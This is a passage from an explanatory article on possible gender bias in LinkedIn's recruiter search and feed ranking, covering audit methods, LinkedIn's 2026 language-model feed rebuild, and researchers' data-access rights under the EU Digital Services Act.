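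Labeling errors alone can cause a result to miss that benchmark. Labels that are 95% accurate are wrong for about one person in 20. If the top 25 really includes ten women and the auditor mistakes one for a man, the skew falls from 0 to −0.105, almost ten times the benchmark. Mistaking a man for a woman also produces a negative score, because the measure always takes the lower value. But random mistakes should leave men short about as often as women, so the fact that women consistently fell short is stronger evidence of a real gap than the missed benchmark.

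Women in the top 25 or top 50 on the first day were also about seven percentage points more likely than men to have dropped out of that group on later days. A recruiter who repeated the search would therefore be less likely to find the same women again than the same men. The researchers could not tell whether people had disappeared because they had been hired or because the algorithm had reordered the list.

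The team worked without LinkedIn's permission and used a cheaper version of the tool that shows only people within three steps of the account holder's network. All the searches came from New York, and the team did not refine them as real recruiters do. The researchers tried to create artificial profiles for controlled tests, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks hindered this. They ask LinkedIn to provide test accounts that real recruiters would never see, which would also make the gender setting much easier to study.

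LinkedIn has said that it uses gender to reorder recruiters' search results, so its denial has a limited scope. None of this establishes how the feed treats women's posts.

### The 2026 rebuild

The 2025 experiments tested a feed that LinkedIn has since replaced. The company published a technical account of the new feed on 12 March 2026, according to PPC Land. VentureBeat reports that LinkedIn replaced five separate ways of gathering posts with a single system based on a language model, and also redesigned the ranking. The company says the new ranking model never uses demographic attributes.

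LinkedIn has continued to change the system, so a gap measured in 2025 may have grown, shrunk or disappeared. Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system*, describes a model that uses language-model representations to choose posts from people a viewer doesn't follow. The question about language has become more important, because a system that relies more on the text of posts has more opportunity to respond to writing style.

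### What outsiders can obtain under EU law

A petition, *Calling for Fair Visibility for All on LinkedIn*, demands an independent equity audit, an explanation of how LinkedIn ranks posts and a formal way to report sudden losses of reach. European law already provides part of this. In 2023, the European Commission designated LinkedIn a "very large online platform", which made it subject to the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms.

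The Act does not forbid unequal reach as such, so TechFinitive goes too far in stating that suppressing certain voices in a feed would contravene it. Article 34 requires LinkedIn to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks its service creates in the EU, including negative effects on fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. LinkedIn must consider how its recommendation systems contribute to these risks, and Article 35 requires it to take reasonable measures to reduce them.

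Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks every year whether the company has met these duties. The company pays for the audit and must publish both the auditor's report and its own risk assessment, though it may remove confidential information. These rules provide much less than the petition asks for, because an auditor could approve LinkedIn's procedures without publishing the average reach of women's and men's posts.

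Article 40 is more promising because it gives researchers access to data. Platforms must let qualifying researchers use information that is already public. On LinkedIn this includes reactions and comments, but impressions are normally visible only to a post's author. Researchers who want internal data must apply to the regulator where the platform is based, which for LinkedIn is Ireland. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and be able to keep the data secure. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

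Researchers could request internal data from 29 October 2025, about three weeks before Jain's reply. Examples in the detailed rules include data about recommendations and the results of tests of new features. Research under this article must concern risks in the EU, which may exclude many of the people in the dispute. Jo Dalton, for example, who reported a 244% rise in reach in an AFP story carried by Mathrubhumi, is based in London, outside the EU.

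Early enforcement dealt mainly with researchers' access to public data. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made this data too difficult for researchers to obtain. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. Earlier, in 2024, after campaigners complained and the Commission asked questions under the Act, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by their membership of LinkedIn groups, which could reveal sensitive characteristics.

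Those cases did not decide whether a platform must disclose creators' reach by gender. A researcher could test this by asking LinkedIn for a table of impressions per post in the EU, broken down by the creator's gender, number of followers and topic. LinkedIn might object that the table would reveal trade secrets. It would have more trouble claiming that it lacks the data, since it has told the press that it checks millions of posts for gender-related disparities.
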